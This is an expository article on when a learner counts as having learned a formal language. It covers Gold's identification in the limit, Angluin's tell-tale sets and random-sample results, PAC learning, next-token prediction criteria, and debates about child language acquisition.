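# When has a learner learned a formal language? Exact identification, random samples, PAC learning and next-token prediction

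## What does it mean to have learned a formal language?

A formal language is a set of strings, which are finite sequences of symbols from a fixed, finite alphabet. The binary numbers divisible by three form a formal language, and so do the valid programs of a programming language. Learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies procedures for working out an unknown language from examples. The subject goes back to *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) by E. Mark Gold, who wanted, among other things, a mathematical account of how children acquire a language from the sentences they hear. Theorists have since proposed several other definitions of success, and a family of languages can be learnable under one definition but provably unlearnable under another. The question of what counts as learning has become practical again because researchers now test neural language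 models by showing them strings from an artificial language and checking what they predict.

### Languages and the machines that define them

The strings over the alphabet {a, b} include a, ab, bba and the empty string, which has no symbols. Any set of these strings, finite or infinite, is a language. For example, the strings in which b never occurs twice in a row form an infinite language, although each string is finite.

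A computer cannot store an infinite set, so it needs a finite rule that sorts strings into members and non-members. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a simple rule of this kind. It consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a subset of accepting states, and a transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA reads a string one symbol at a time, uses the transition function to change state, and accepts the string if the final state is an accepting state.

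A machine with three states, Start, After-b and Trap, can recognize the language of strings of a's and b's that never contain bb. It begins in Start, where an a leaves it in place and a b moves it to After-b. In After-b, an a returns it to Start, but a second b sends it to Trap, which it can never leave. Only Start and After-b are accepting states. Reading abab takes the machine through Start, After-b, Start and After-b, so it accepts. Reading abba takes it through Start, After-b, Trap and Trap, so it rejects.

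A language is regular if some DFA recognises it. Some very simple languages are not regular. One example is the language made up of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with as many b's as a's. A machine that checks these strings has to keep count of the a's it has read. That count has no upper limit, so a DFA, which has a fixed number of states, cannot keep it.

A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) generates strings instead of judging them. Each state has a probability for every transition out of it and a probability of stopping, and within each state these add up to 1, as in the formal definition in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024). The three-state machine turns into a PFA as follows. In Start, it writes a with probability 1/2, writes b with probability 1/4 and stops with probability 1/4. In After-b, it writes a with probability 3/4 and stops with probability 1/4. A second b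 has probability 0, so the machine never enters Trap, and Trap drops out. The string aba then has probability

1/2 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/128,

or about 2.3%, where the last factor is the chance of stopping after the final a. The string abba has probability 0. Since the chance of stopping is 1/4 in both states, the strings of length n have a total probability of (3/4)ⁿ × 1/4, and these totals add up to 1 over all lengths, as they should.

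If we change the numbers in Start to 1/10 for a, 8/10 for b and 1/10 for stopping, the machine still produces exactly the strings without a double b, but in very different proportions. So one language can have many distributions, and a learner might get the language right but the distribution wrong. In *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, Heinz (2010) describes both as functions. A language assigns 1 or 0 to every possible string, while a stochastic language assigns every string a number between 0 and 1, with all the numbers adding up to 1.

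A PFA also predicts the next symbol. After writing ab, the machine is in state After-b, and its next step depends only on that state. It writes a with probability 3/4, ends the string with probability 1/4, and never writes b. These probabilities are the next-token distribution at that point, where a token is the unit that a language model predicts, here a single symbol. Because the current state of such an automaton holds everything relevant about the symbols so far, *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) treats transition probabilities as probabilities of the next symbol given all the earlier ones. If an end-of-string mark counts as one more symbol, a PFA is a small language model. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) translates PFAs into language models in this way.

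*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how neural networks learn artificial languages, uses a slightly different convention, in which PFAs have no stopping probabilities and the length of each string is chosen separately. Each PFA then defines a proper distribution over the strings of each given length.

### Learners, and a family to try them on

A learner is a procedure that takes the examples seen so far and returns a guess. Heinz points out that this definition covers neural networks and Bayesian statistics as well as hand-written algorithms, so a theorem about all learners applies to them too. The guess has to be a finite description, such as an automaton, because the language itself may be infinite.

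Under a definition this wide, a procedure that ignores its examples and always answers "the strings without a double b" is a learner, and it is always correct when that language is the target. Any single language is therefore trivially learnable, so the useful question is whether one learner can succeed on every member of a family without being told which member is the target. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) corrects several cognitive scientists who had attributed the difficulty of learning to the complexity of individual languages. In Gold's theory, the difficulty depends on how the languages in a family relate to one another.

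One simple family of languages, the initial-segment family, illustrates most of the difficulties. Its alphabet contains only the symbol a. For each whole number k ≥ 1, the family includes the language Lₖ = {a, aa, ..., aᵏ}, so L₃ contains a, aa and aaa. It also includes one infinite language, L∞, which contains every non-empty string of a's. Every language in the family is regular. A DFA for Lₖ counts up to k and enters a trap state after that, and a DFA for L∞ needs two states. Johnson calls the general pattern the "Gold Property", meaning an infinite chain of languages, each a proper subset of the next, together with their union.

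Suppose a learner has seen a, aaa and aa. These examples rule out L₁ and L₂, which lack aaa. L₃, L₄ and every later member fit, and so does L∞. If the target is L₃, no further example from it will contradict any of the larger languages.

### What "learned" leaves open

Whether the learner in this example has learned anything depends on what the examples are, who picks them, what the learner must output, how accurate the output must be, how often the learner must succeed, and on which targets.

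Gold considered two sources of examples. A text lists every string of the target language and nothing else, in any order, with repeats allowed. A text for L₃ might begin a, aaa, a, aa and then repeat these strings forever. An informant lists all possible strings and labels each one as in the language or not, so an informant for L₃ eventually labels aaaa as not in the language. The order need not be helpful, and proofs usually let an adversary choose it. The alternative is to draw each string independently from a fixed probability distribution. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) adopts the standard condition that a distribution is valid if it gives positive probability to exactly the strings of one language in the family.

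The learner may have to output a name for the language (an automaton, a grammar or a position in a numbered list), a classifier that answers yes or no for any new string, or a probability distribution. Many automata recognise the same language, so a language can have more than one correct name. Gold required the learner's guesses to settle on one of them. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) lets the learner switch between names forever, as long as they all belong to the right language.

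The required accuracy makes a large difference even in the tiny family above. Let the target be L∞, and let the string of j a's turn up with probability 1/2ʲ. After a thousand draws or so, the longest string may be ten a's long, and a cautious learner guesses L₁₀. This guess is wrong if the task is to name the language, because L₁₀ lacks infinitely many of the target's strings. But it is excellent for classifying strings from this distribution, because the missing strings have a total probability of 1/1,024. It also matters whether the learner has a deadline. Gold's criterion, identification in the limit, sets none. The learner guesses again after each example, and it succeeds if after finitely many wrong guesses it guesses the right language forever, even if it doesn't know when that has happened.

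A strict definition of learning requires success on every possible sequence of examples, so failure on even one sequence disqualifies the learner. A more lenient definition requires success only with some probability, and the randomness can come from the examples or from the learner. Dana Angluin, in a 1988 technical report, studied examples drawn at random, while Pitt (1984), in *Characterization of Probabilistic Inference*, let the learner flip coins and required it to identify each target with at least a fixed probability p.

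Classical theorists nearly always require the learner to succeed on every target language in the family, including the hardest. Another option is to draw the target itself from a prior, a probability distribution over languages, and score the learner on average. A learner that always answers L∞ fails the classical test, but it is right 90% of the time under a prior that picks L∞ with probability 0.9.

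| Criterion | Examples, and who picks them | Output | Accuracy | How often it must succeed | Over which targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Text or informant, in any order | A name for the language | Exact, after finitely many wrong guesses | On every sequence | Every language in the family |
| Angluin (1988) | Independent random draws from a valid distribution | A name for the language | Exact, after finitely many wrong guesses | With at least a set probability over the draws | Every language in the family |
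| Pitt, applied to languages | Text, in any order | A name for the language | Exact, after finitely many wrong guesses | With probability at least p over the learner's coin flips, on every text | Every language in the family |
| Valiant, in today's form | Random strings with yes/no labels, from any distribution | A classifier | Error at most ε, in polynomial time | With probability at least 1 − δ | Every language in the family |
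| Language-model test of Akyürek and colleagues | A finite number of random strings from a PFA | A next-token distribution | Approximate | Scored on average over positions in the strings | Scored on average over a fixed prior |

Two of the rows clarify the history. Pitt's 1984 paper is about learning functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. Charikar and colleagues rightly separate that problem from language learning, because a full list of a function's values is as informative as an informant, while a text contains only positive examples. Heinz credits the version for texts to Pitt's 1985 work and to Wiehagen and colleagues.

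The row for Leslie Valiant gives the modern definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which differs from the original in *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). The targets there were Boolean functions, which turn a list of true-or-false values into a single true or false. The learner received random positive examples and could also query an oracle about whether cases of its own choosing were instances of the target. The learned program could miss some positive cases but could never accept a negative one. A single parameter h limited both the share of positive cases missed and the chance of failure: with h = 100, the learner had to succeed with probability at least 99%, and success meant missing at most 1% of the positive cases, weighted by how often they occur. Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise, and the modern definition uses two,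 ε and δ. The 1984 definition already limited running time, unlike Gold's, under which a successful learner may need an absurd amount of time.

All the classical criteria in the table were in print by 1989, when Pitt's *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* appeared in the *Journal of the ACM*. Thirty-five years later, Akyürek and colleagues studied whether neural networks can learn a new formal language from examples in their input. They cited Gold, Angluin, Pitt and Valiant, but chose a criterion that matches none of the four. Under this criterion, a model has learned a language to the extent that it approximately predicts the next-token distribution from a finite set of samples. They score that prediction over languages drawn from a fixed prior and do not require success on every language in a family.

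## Can a learner name the exact language from examples alone?

Gold wanted "a precise model for the intuitive notion 'able to speak a language'" (quoted in Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*). People speak a language without being able to write down all its rules, so he assumed that a learner has to get the rules from examples. In his model, the learner's final guess must be exactly right, but the learner may take as long as it needs and make any finite number of mistakes. Even so, some very simple families of languages are impossible to learn.

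### Gold's model

In this model, the learner knows the family of possible languages in advance. A teacher secretly picks one member and presents it through a text or an informant, one example at a time, without end. The learner names a language after each example. A learner identifies the family from text if it eventually settles on a correct name for the chosen language, whichever member the teacher picks and whichever text the teacher uses.

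The teacher never tells the learner whether a guess is right. Suppose the target is L₃ from the initial-segment family, and the learner always guesses the language that ends with the longest string so far. After a, aaa and aa it guesses L₃, and it never has to change that guess. But the same three examples could also begin a text for L₅ in which aaaa first appears after a million repetitions of a, and the learner can't tell which text it is receiving. In the lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, Shafer (2021) compares the learner to a scientist, who drops a hypothesis when an observation contradicts it but never gets final confirmation that a hypothesis is true. Gold also defined a stricter criterion, under which the learner must announce when it has identified the language. Even the family of all finite languages can't be learned under that criterion.

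Under the ordinary criterion, a learner can identify any finite language by always guessing exactly the set of strings it has seen. A text eventually includes every string in the target language, so after finitely many examples the guess is correct and never changes.

A family of infinite languages can also be easy to identify. In Shafer's example, each whole number n has a language containing every whole number except n. The learner guesses that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. If the target lacks 7, the numbers 1 to 6 eventually appear and 7 never does, so the learner settles on the right answer. If we add the set of all whole numbers to this family, no learner can identify every language in it.

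### Gold's theorem

The initial-segment family behaves in the same way. Without the infinite language L∞, the learner can name the language that ends with the longest string so far, and it will succeed on every target. With L∞ in the family, every learner fails. To prove this, we take any learner at all and construct a text that defeats it. Imagine an adversary who chooses the examples and knows how the learner works:

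1. The adversary shows a, over and over, until the learner guesses L₁.
2. The adversary then shows aa, over and over, until the learner guesses L₂.
3. The adversary then shows aaa until the learner guesses L₃, and continues in this way with longer and longer strings.

The adversary gets stuck if the learner never guesses L₃, however often it sees aaa. The sequence then consists of some copies of a, some copies of aa and endless copies of aaa. This is a proper text for L₃, because it contains every string of L₃ and no others, but the learner never settles on L₃. The learner fails in the same way if the adversary gets stuck at any other stage.

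If the adversary never gets stuck, every string of a's appears in the sequence, so the sequence is a text for L∞. But the learner guesses L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on without end, and because it changes its guess infinitely often, it fails to identify L∞. Every learner therefore fails on some text for some language in the family.

The adversary is only a convenient way to describe the sequence. Johnson points out that the proof only requires a bad text to exist, so nobody has to look inside the learner to find it. The proof also places no limit on the learner's memory, intelligence or computing power. Gold considered only computable learners, but the argument applies to any function from finite sequences of examples to guesses.

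Scholz (2004), in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, describes two imaginary learners who fail in opposite ways. Cautious Connie never guesses an infinite language while a finite one fits the examples, so on a text for L∞ she guesses larger and larger finite languages forever. Bold Bonnie is willing to guess an infinite language, but if she guesses L∞ when the target is L₁₀, every later example fits her guess and she never finds out that it is too large.

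A compromise between them still fails on some sequences of examples. Suppose a learner guesses L∞ whenever a new longest string has appeared within the last thousand examples, and otherwise guesses the finite language whose longest string is the longest seen so far. If the target is L₁₀, the string of ten a's eventually appears, no longer string follows, and within a thousand examples the learner switches to L₁₀ for good. If the target is L∞ and the strings arrive in order of length, the learner guesses L∞ every time. But the adversary can wait for two thousand examples before showing each longer string, which makes the learner switch back and forth forever between L∞ and ever larger finite languages. If the learner waits longer, or adjusts its waiting time as it goes, the adversary can still defeat it by waiting longer than the learner does.

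This compromise learner does meet a weaker standard, which *Formal models of language learning* (Pinker, 1979) attributes to Feldman's 1972 work. The learner must eventually abandon each wrong language for good and must guess the right one infinitely often, but it need not stick to it. On a text for L∞, the compromise learner drops each finite language when a longer string appears and returns to L∞ each time. Feldman proved that learners can meet this standard for the primitive recursive languages. These are the languages whose membership can be tested by a program in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts, and they include nearly every language a programmer would need to test.

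The proof of Gold's theorem works beyond strings of a's, for any family with the Gold Property, meaning that the family contains an infinite chain of nested languages and their union. Theorists call a family superfinite if it includes every finite language and at least one infinite language. Every superfinite family has the Gold Property, because we can list the strings of the infinite language as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and the finite languages {s₁}, {s₁, s₂}, {s₁, s₂, s₃} and so on then form a chain whose union is the infinite language.

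The regular languages are a superfinite family, because a DFA can recognise any finite language and some infinite ones. The context-free languages are also superfinite. Their grammars replace one auxiliary symbol at a time, regardless of its neighbours. The two rules "replace S by ab" and "replace S by aSb" generate the language containing ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, which no DFA can recognise. No learner can identify either family from text. Adding languages to a family cannot make it identifiable, because the learner would still have to succeed on the original ones.

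### Why negative examples remove the obstacle

With an informant, Bonnie would discover her mistake. If she guesses L∞ when the target is L₁₀, the informant will eventually show her the string of eleven a's labeled "no".

Gold's general method for informants is called identification by enumeration. The learner lists the languages in the family and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Suppose the list is L∞, L₁, L₂, L₃, ... and the target is L₃. If the informant first labels a as "yes", the learner guesses L∞. If aaaa comes next with the label "no", the learner rules out L∞ and guesses L₁. When aa gets a "yes", it moves to L₂, and when aaa gets a "yes", it moves to L₃, where it stays.

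The method works for any family of languages that the learner can list, if the learner can also check whether a given string belongs to a given language. Each wrong language listed before the target differs from it on at least one string. The informant eventually labels that string, which eliminates the wrong language. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition* (Clark and Lappin, 2010) uses the target's position in the list to bound the number of errors.

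The same list fails with a text, because no positive example contradicts L∞. The learner can't put the small languages first either, because infinitely many of them would come before L∞ and a search through the list would never reach it.

Clark and Lappin say that all recursive languages (those for which some program can decide membership) are identifiable from an informant. This is correct if the learner can be any function. For computable learners, Gold proved, in a result Johnson gives in an appendix, that the primitive recursive languages are identifiable from an informant but the recursive languages as a whole are not. Pinker explains that this is because a program can list the primitive recursive grammars one by one, but no program can list exactly the grammars that have a decision procedure.

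Gold also found that positive examples are enough even for very large families of languages if the teacher must choose the string at each time t by a primitive recursive rule. The learner can go through a list of all such rules, discarding each one when it predicts the wrong string. After finitely many errors it reaches a rule that predicts the whole text and therefore generates the target language. A learner can identify every recursively enumerable language this way, meaning every language whose strings some program can list, although the rule may not give it a way to test whether a string belongs to the language. This works because the time at which each string appears is also evidence. Pinker finds it hard to believe that the sentences a child hears depend on time in this way.

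### Tell-tale sets

Gold's theorem rules out many families, but it doesn't determine exactly which ones are identifiable from text. Angluin answered that question in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980), using tell-tale sets. A tell-tale set for a language L is a finite set of strings from L such that no language in the family that contains all of them is a proper subset of L. After seeing the tell-tale set, a learner can safely guess L. If the target is instead a larger language or one that only partly overlaps with L, a later example will fall outside L and expose the error.

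In Johnson's statement of the theorem, the learner can be any function, and a family of languages that can be put in a numbered list is identifiable from text exactly when every language in it has a tell-tale set. If the learner has to be a computer program, a program must also be able to find these finite sets, which can exist even when no program can find them. Angluin considered what Lange and colleagues call indexed families, in which the languages are numbered and a single program can decide, for any number and any string, whether the language with that number contains the string. A program can identify such a family exactly when another program can take the number of any language and list a tell-tale set for it. The second program may print the strings one at a time and need not indicate when the list is complete.

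Shafer proves both directions of the computable version. First suppose we have the program that lists tell-tale sets. After n examples, the learner goes through the first n languages in the numbered list and guesses the first one that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale strings, as far as the program has printed them in n steps, all appear among the examples.

The target passes both tests from some point on, because its tell-tale set is finite and all of it eventually appears in the text. If a different language earlier in the list lacks some string of the target, it fails the first test when that string appears. Otherwise it strictly contains the target. The target then can't contain that language's whole tell-tale set, because the definition of a tell-tale set rules out a strictly smaller language in the list that contains it. So at least one of the tell-tale strings never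 appears in the text, and the language fails the second test once the program has printed that string. Only finitely many languages come before the target, and after all of them have failed for good, the learner guesses the target forever.

The other direction starts from a learner that identifies the family and extracts tell-tale sets from it. Shafer uses the locking sequence, an idea from a 1975 paper by Lenore and Manuel Blum. A locking sequence for a language L is a finite sequence of strings from L after which the learner guesses L and no further strings from L will change its guess. A learner that identifies L must have a locking sequence for L. Without one, an adversary could always find more strings from L that change the learner's guess. By alternating between showing such strings and showing the next item from a full list of L, the adversary would produce a text for L on which the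 learner never settles, contradicting the assumption that it identifies L.

The strings in the locking sequence form a tell-tale set for L. If the family also contained a proper subset of L that included all these strings, the adversary could show the locking sequence and then continue with a text for the smaller language. The whole sequence would be a text for that language, but every string in it would also belong to L, so the learner would keep guessing L and fail.

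In the computable version, a program searches for continuations that change the learner's guess. Whenever it finds one, it prints the strings in it and the next string of L, adds them to the sequence, and searches again. It can succeed only finitely many times, because otherwise it would build a text on which the learner never settles. The set of printed strings is therefore finite, but the program searches forever after its last success, so an observer can't tell that the set is already complete.

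In the initial-segment family, the longest string of each finite member is by itself a tell-tale set for that member. For example, aaa is enough for L₃, because every member that contains aaa also contains a and aa. But L∞ has no tell-tale set, which makes the whole family unidentifiable. Any finite set of strings from L∞ has a longest string, and if its length is m, then Lₘ contains the whole set but is strictly smaller than L∞.

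The pattern languages, which Angluin also introduced, are an identifiable family. A pattern is a string of ordinary symbols and variables. Its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same replacement wherever the variable occurs. Over the alphabet {a, b}, the pattern axb gives all strings of length three or more that begin with a and end with b. The pattern xx gives all strings made of a shorter string written twice, such as aa, bb and abab.

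Since every variable stands for at least one symbol, a string can't be shorter than its pattern. So a given string matches only finitely many patterns, if we ignore variable names. To find a tell-tale set for a pattern language L, we start with any string in L. For each of the finitely many pattern languages that contain this string and are strictly smaller than L, we add a string from L that the smaller language lacks. For the pattern xx, we can start with aa. The only strictly smaller pattern language that contains aa is {aa}, the language of the pattern aa. Adding bb excludes it, so {aa, bb} is a tell-tale set. A program can search for all the missing strings in parallel and print each one it finds, which is all that the computable condition requires.

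The language of the pattern xx is not context-free, so no DFA can recognise it. Some pattern languages are therefore more complex than any regular language, yet the class of pattern languages is identifiable and the class of regular languages is not. Gold's theorem does not apply to the pattern languages because they include very few finite languages. A pattern with no variables gives one string, and any other pattern gives infinitely many.

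If variables may also stand for the empty string, a short string can come from a very long pattern, and this argument no longer works. For many years nobody knew whether the extended family was still identifiable. Lange and colleagues credit Daniel Reidenbach with proving that it is not identifiable for several alphabet sizes.

### What the theorem implies about children

Children seem to learn from something like a text. Pinker reviewed the evidence available in 1979 and concluded that adults rarely correct children's grammar and that children take little notice of corrections. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon had also found no difference in how parents responded to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If children get only positive examples, and if human languages form a family that no learner can identify from positive examples, it is hard to see how any child learns to speak.

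Gold suggested that the family of possible human languages may be much smaller than the grammar theories of his time implied. He wrote that even if English is context-sensitive, it doesn't follow that every context-sensitive language could occur naturally. (Context-sensitive grammars may make a replacement depend on neighbouring symbols.) He treated a smaller family as equivalent to the child starting out with more information. His positive theorems correspond to two other possible explanations of how children learn language. The child might get negative evidence after all, or the sentences might arrive in a restricted order.

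Pinker added that a learner could use the statistics of the examples or aim for less than exact success. But a preference for simple grammars doesn't help in Gold's setting. A very simple grammar generates all possible strings, so no text contradicts it. If the target language needs a more complex grammar, a learner that always picks the simplest grammar consistent with the text will never reach it.

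Many linguists took up Gold's first suggestion. Pinker wrote that it leads to "at least a weak form of nativism", the view that children are born with some knowledge of what human languages are like. The linguist Kenneth Wexler went further in a 1999 passage that Clark and Lappin quote, counting results from learnability theory among the strongest arguments for innateness because, he argued, no possible mechanism could learn human grammars without serious constraints on them.

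Johnson sets out the following argument. If nothing constrains language acquisition, then either children have access to negative data or natural languages are unlearnable. But children have no access to negative data, and natural languages are learnable, so there must be constraints. These would have to be innate, so children have innate constraints on language acquisition.

Some philosophers objected that children have indirect negative evidence. Jesse Prinz suggested that children predict what adults will say and treat a failed prediction as evidence against the rule behind it. Johnson replies that the theorem still applies, because it covers all learners, including those that make such predictions. He is right about this. The compromise learner described above uses missing strings as evidence in the same way, and the adversary still defeats it.

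Scholz raises a related objection to the psychologist Brian MacWhinney's proposal that children infer which sentences are ungrammatical from what they don't hear. Gold's positive result needs an informant that eventually labels every string. A child who has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause should not conclude that grammar forbids combining them. No child has heard more than a tiny part of a language, so a learner who treats every unheard sentence as ungrammatical will keep making mistakes.

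Johnson's own objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. A family is identifiable, in Gold's sense, if some learner succeeds on every text in a finite time, with no limit on how long that time is. It is acquirable, in the sense that matters to psychologists, if nearly every normal child in nearly every normal environment learns the language, or something close enough to it, between the ages of about one and five. Neither property implies the other, because identifiability needs only one successful learner but requires that learner to succeed even on texts designed to mislead, which no child ever meets.

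If "learnable" means acquirable, children clearly show that natural languages are learnable, but Gold's theorem gives no reason to think they would be unlearnable without constraints. If it means identifiable in Gold's sense, the theorem is relevant, but children's success no longer shows that natural languages are learnable. Some bizarre sequence of English sentences might make every possible learner fail without affecting any actual child. Johnson compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but causes no trouble for people who use calculators.

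This objection seems decisive against using the theorem as a proof of innate grammar, though children may still have innate grammatical knowledge, and other evidence may support that. The argument also has a separate problem from the one Johnson raises. Scholz notes that the theorem applies only if the family of natural languages is superfinite or, by the more general proof, contains an infinite chain of languages together with the chain's union. Pinker observes that every human language allows sentences of unlimited length, so no human language is finite. The family of human languages is therefore not superfinite, and a nativist who relies on Gold would have to show that it contains such a chain made up of infinite languages.

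Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, also reject Gold's inference that if only a small family of languages is learnable, the child must start with knowledge of that family. Their example is a learner that memorises the strings it sees and gets only 1,000 examples. It can't learn a language with a million strings, but nothing in its program describes the languages it can learn. The limit comes from the procedure and the amount of data. A child's learning method might likewise work for human languages and fail for others without containing any description of a possible human language. This argument leaves room for some innate contribution, since the method itself has to come from somewhere, but its conclusion is much weaker than Wexler's.

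### Hostile examples and unlimited time

Gold's criterion has two weaknesses as a test of practical learners. Clark and Lappin note that one makes learning unrealistically hard, because the learner has to cope with the most misleading order of examples, while the other makes it unrealistically easy, because the learner has unlimited time.

The adversary is powerful because it controls the order and frequency of the strings. People learn much from frequencies. Shafer imagines Alice, who eats lunch with Bob every day in a cafeteria that serves pasta, soup and salad. If Bob has never ordered salad, Alice will expect him not to order it tomorrow, and she will be more confident after a hundred lunches than after two. Shafer suggests that children stop saying "goed" in a similar way, because they often hear "go" but almost never hear "goed". In Gold's model such reasoning is unsafe, because the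 adversary can hold back any string for as long as it likes. It would lose this control if the examples were drawn at random.

Even the positive results are hard to use because they set no limit on how long the learner may take. Pinker calculates that there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ finite-state grammars with seven symbols and seven states, and a learner using identification by enumeration would have to test all of them before moving on to larger ones. Gold proved that any method that finds some languages sooner than enumeration must find others later, so no method is better in all cases.

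We also can't simply add a deadline to Gold's criterion. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after hearing roughly 4,280,000 sentences. Suppose a learner must name the exact language by then, on every text, and the family contains just two languages, which share one sentence. The adversary repeats the shared sentence 4,280,000 times. Whichever language the learner names, the adversary can continue with a text for the other one, so the learner has missed the deadline. Without a deadline, a learner could easily identify either language, but nobody could say in advance how many examples it would need.

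## Does it help if the examples are drawn at random?

In Angluin's 1988 report, each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The distribution is valid for the target language, meaning that it can produce every string in the language and no others. The learner succeeds if it identifies the target in the limit with probability 1.

Drawing the examples at random can't make learning harder. A string with probability q fails to appear in n draws with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so with probability 1 every string of the target eventually appears. An endless sequence of draws is therefore a text with probability 1, and a learner that succeeds on every text also succeeds here. Random draws let a learner identify many more families than Gold's theorem allows if it knows which distribution goes with each language, but they don't help a learner that must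 succeed under every valid distribution.

### Missing strings as evidence

Take the initial-segment family again, and suppose the learner knows that if the target is L∞, the string of j a's has probability 2⁻ʲ. Each draw from L∞ then has length five or less with probability 31/32. The chance that 100 draws are all that short is (31/32)¹⁰⁰, about 0.04, and for 200 draws it is about 0.002. A learner that has seen 100 strings, none longer than aaaaa, therefore has fairly good evidence against L∞, although no example has contradicted it.

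A simple rule lets the learner identify the language from this evidence. Let n be the number of draws so far and m the length of the longest string among them. The learner guesses L∞ if 4ᵐ is at least n, and otherwise guesses Lₘ.

If the target is L₅, the string aaaaa eventually appears and nothing longer ever does. Since 4⁵ = 1,024, the learner guesses L₅ from the 1,025th draw onwards, or from the first appearance of aaaaa if that comes later. If the target is L∞, the learner is wrong after n draws only if all of them were unusually short, which has probability at most e^(−√n). The expected number of wrong guesses is the sum of these probabilities over all n, which is less than 2, so the number is finite with probability 1. The learner therefore identifies every language in the family with probability 1, even though no learner can identify the family from text.

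The rule depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. Suppose the string of j a's in L∞ has probability 15/16ʲ, so that long strings are much rarer. After 1,024 draws the learner guesses L∞ only if it has seen a string of at least five a's. Such strings have a total probability of 1/65,536, so the chance that it has seen one is less than 2%, and its chance of being right is even smaller at later stages. A rule that waited for more draws at each stage would work for this distribution, but it would fail for some other distribution.

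### Why arbitrary distributions bring nothing back

Angluin proved that this happens to every learner. In Kalavasis and colleagues' version of the result, if a family fails the tell-tale condition, then for every learner there is a valid distribution on which it fails with probability at least 1/3. Kapur and Bilardi, in *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input*, showed that the exact threshold for indexed families is a success probability of 1/2. A learner can exceed 1/2 on every valid distribution only if the family is already learnable from all texts.

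For the initial-segment family, we can prove this by turning Gold's adversary into a distribution. Suppose a learner identifies every language in the family with probability at least p, whatever the valid distribution. We now choose probabilities for the strings of L∞, one string at a time:

1. Give a all the probability. This distribution is valid for L₁, so after some number of draws, say 1,000, the learner guesses L₁.
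2. Move one millionth of the probability to aa. The first 1,000 draws are still all a with probability 99.9%, so the learner almost certainly still guesses L₁ at that point. But the distribution is now valid for L₂, so at some later time, say after 50 million draws, the learner guesses L₂ with probability close to p.
3. Move a far smaller amount to aaa, so small that aaa will probably not appear in the first 50 million draws. The learner's behaviour up to then hardly changes, but it must now eventually guess L₃.

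If we continue this way and make the amounts shrink fast enough, the final distribution gives every string of a's a positive probability, so it is valid for L∞. But at infinitely many moments the learner names a finite language with probability close to p, so with probability at least p it names finite languages infinitely often. It therefore identifies L∞ with probability at most 1 − p. We assumed that this probability is at least p, so p can't be more than 1/2.

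The strings that Gold's adversary would show late are so rare under this distribution that they arrive about as late in a random sample. Such a distribution need not be hard to describe, though it may look contrived. Kalavasis and colleagues note that Angluin's negative result still holds when a computer program can generate the distribution.

The threshold of 1/2 is the best possible, because a learner can use the order of the examples as a fair coin toss. It guesses L₁ while it has seen only a, and checks successive pairs of draws until it finds one with two different strings. The shorter string is equally likely to come first or second. If it comes first, the learner guesses L∞ forever. If it comes second, the learner always guesses the finite language whose longest string is the longest seen so far. It succeeds with probability 1/2 on every target except L₁, on which it always succeeds.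 Angluin's proof used Pitt's earlier theorems about learners that toss coins, and Charikar and colleagues have since reconstructed that argument in detail.

A learner that doesn't know the distribution can still approximate it by reporting the observed frequency of each string. Vitányi and Chater (2013) point out in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* that these frequencies converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, whatever the distribution. But the learner reports only strings it has already seen, so if the target is L∞, its report describes a finite language at every stage.

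### How much the learner has to know

Researchers had linked languages to known distributions long before Angluin's report. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, attached probabilities to the rules of context-free grammars, so that each grammar determines how likely every sentence is. Horning's "enumerative Bayesian procedure" also gives each grammar a prior probability. After each sentence, it uses Bayes' theorem to combine this prior with the probability of the sample under each grammar. Horning wanted a procedure whose probability of settling on the true grammar would approach 1 as the sample grew.

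In the initial-segment family, a learner can use Bayes' theorem to treat missing strings as evidence. Suppose the learner considers only L₅ and L∞, and thinks them equally likely at first. The strings in L₅ have the same relative probabilities as they do under L∞, scaled up to add up to 1, so each is 32/31 times as likely under L₅ as under L∞. After 100 strings of length five or less, L₅ is (32/31)¹⁰⁰, or about 24, times as likely as L∞, so the learner gives L₅ a probability of 96%. If aaaaaa then appears, the probability of L₅ drops to zero.

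Angluin's report covered a more general case. In Vitányi and Chater's summary, the learner has a numbered list of candidate distributions that includes the true one, and a single program that can calculate any probability under any candidate to any desired accuracy. The learner needs neither grammars nor prior probabilities. It compares the frequencies in its sample with the probabilities each candidate assigns, and identifies the true distribution with probability 1. This also identifies the language, which is the set of strings with positive probability.

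Vitányi and Chater extended the result to more collections of computable distributions, including some for which a program can only list the members or only list the non-members. Their main tool is the strong law of large numbers, the theorem that observed frequencies converge to true probabilities. In their proof outline, after n draws the learner looks at the first n candidates and chooses the one closest to the observed frequencies.

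Taken literally, this rule can fail when the candidates are very close together. Suppose the candidates are coins whose probabilities of heads are 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and so on, and the true coin is fair. After 1,000 flips, the first 1,000 candidates include nearly all the multiples of 1/1,024. The fair coin is then the closest match only if exactly 500 flips came up heads, which has a probability of about 2.5%, and this probability falls as the flips continue.

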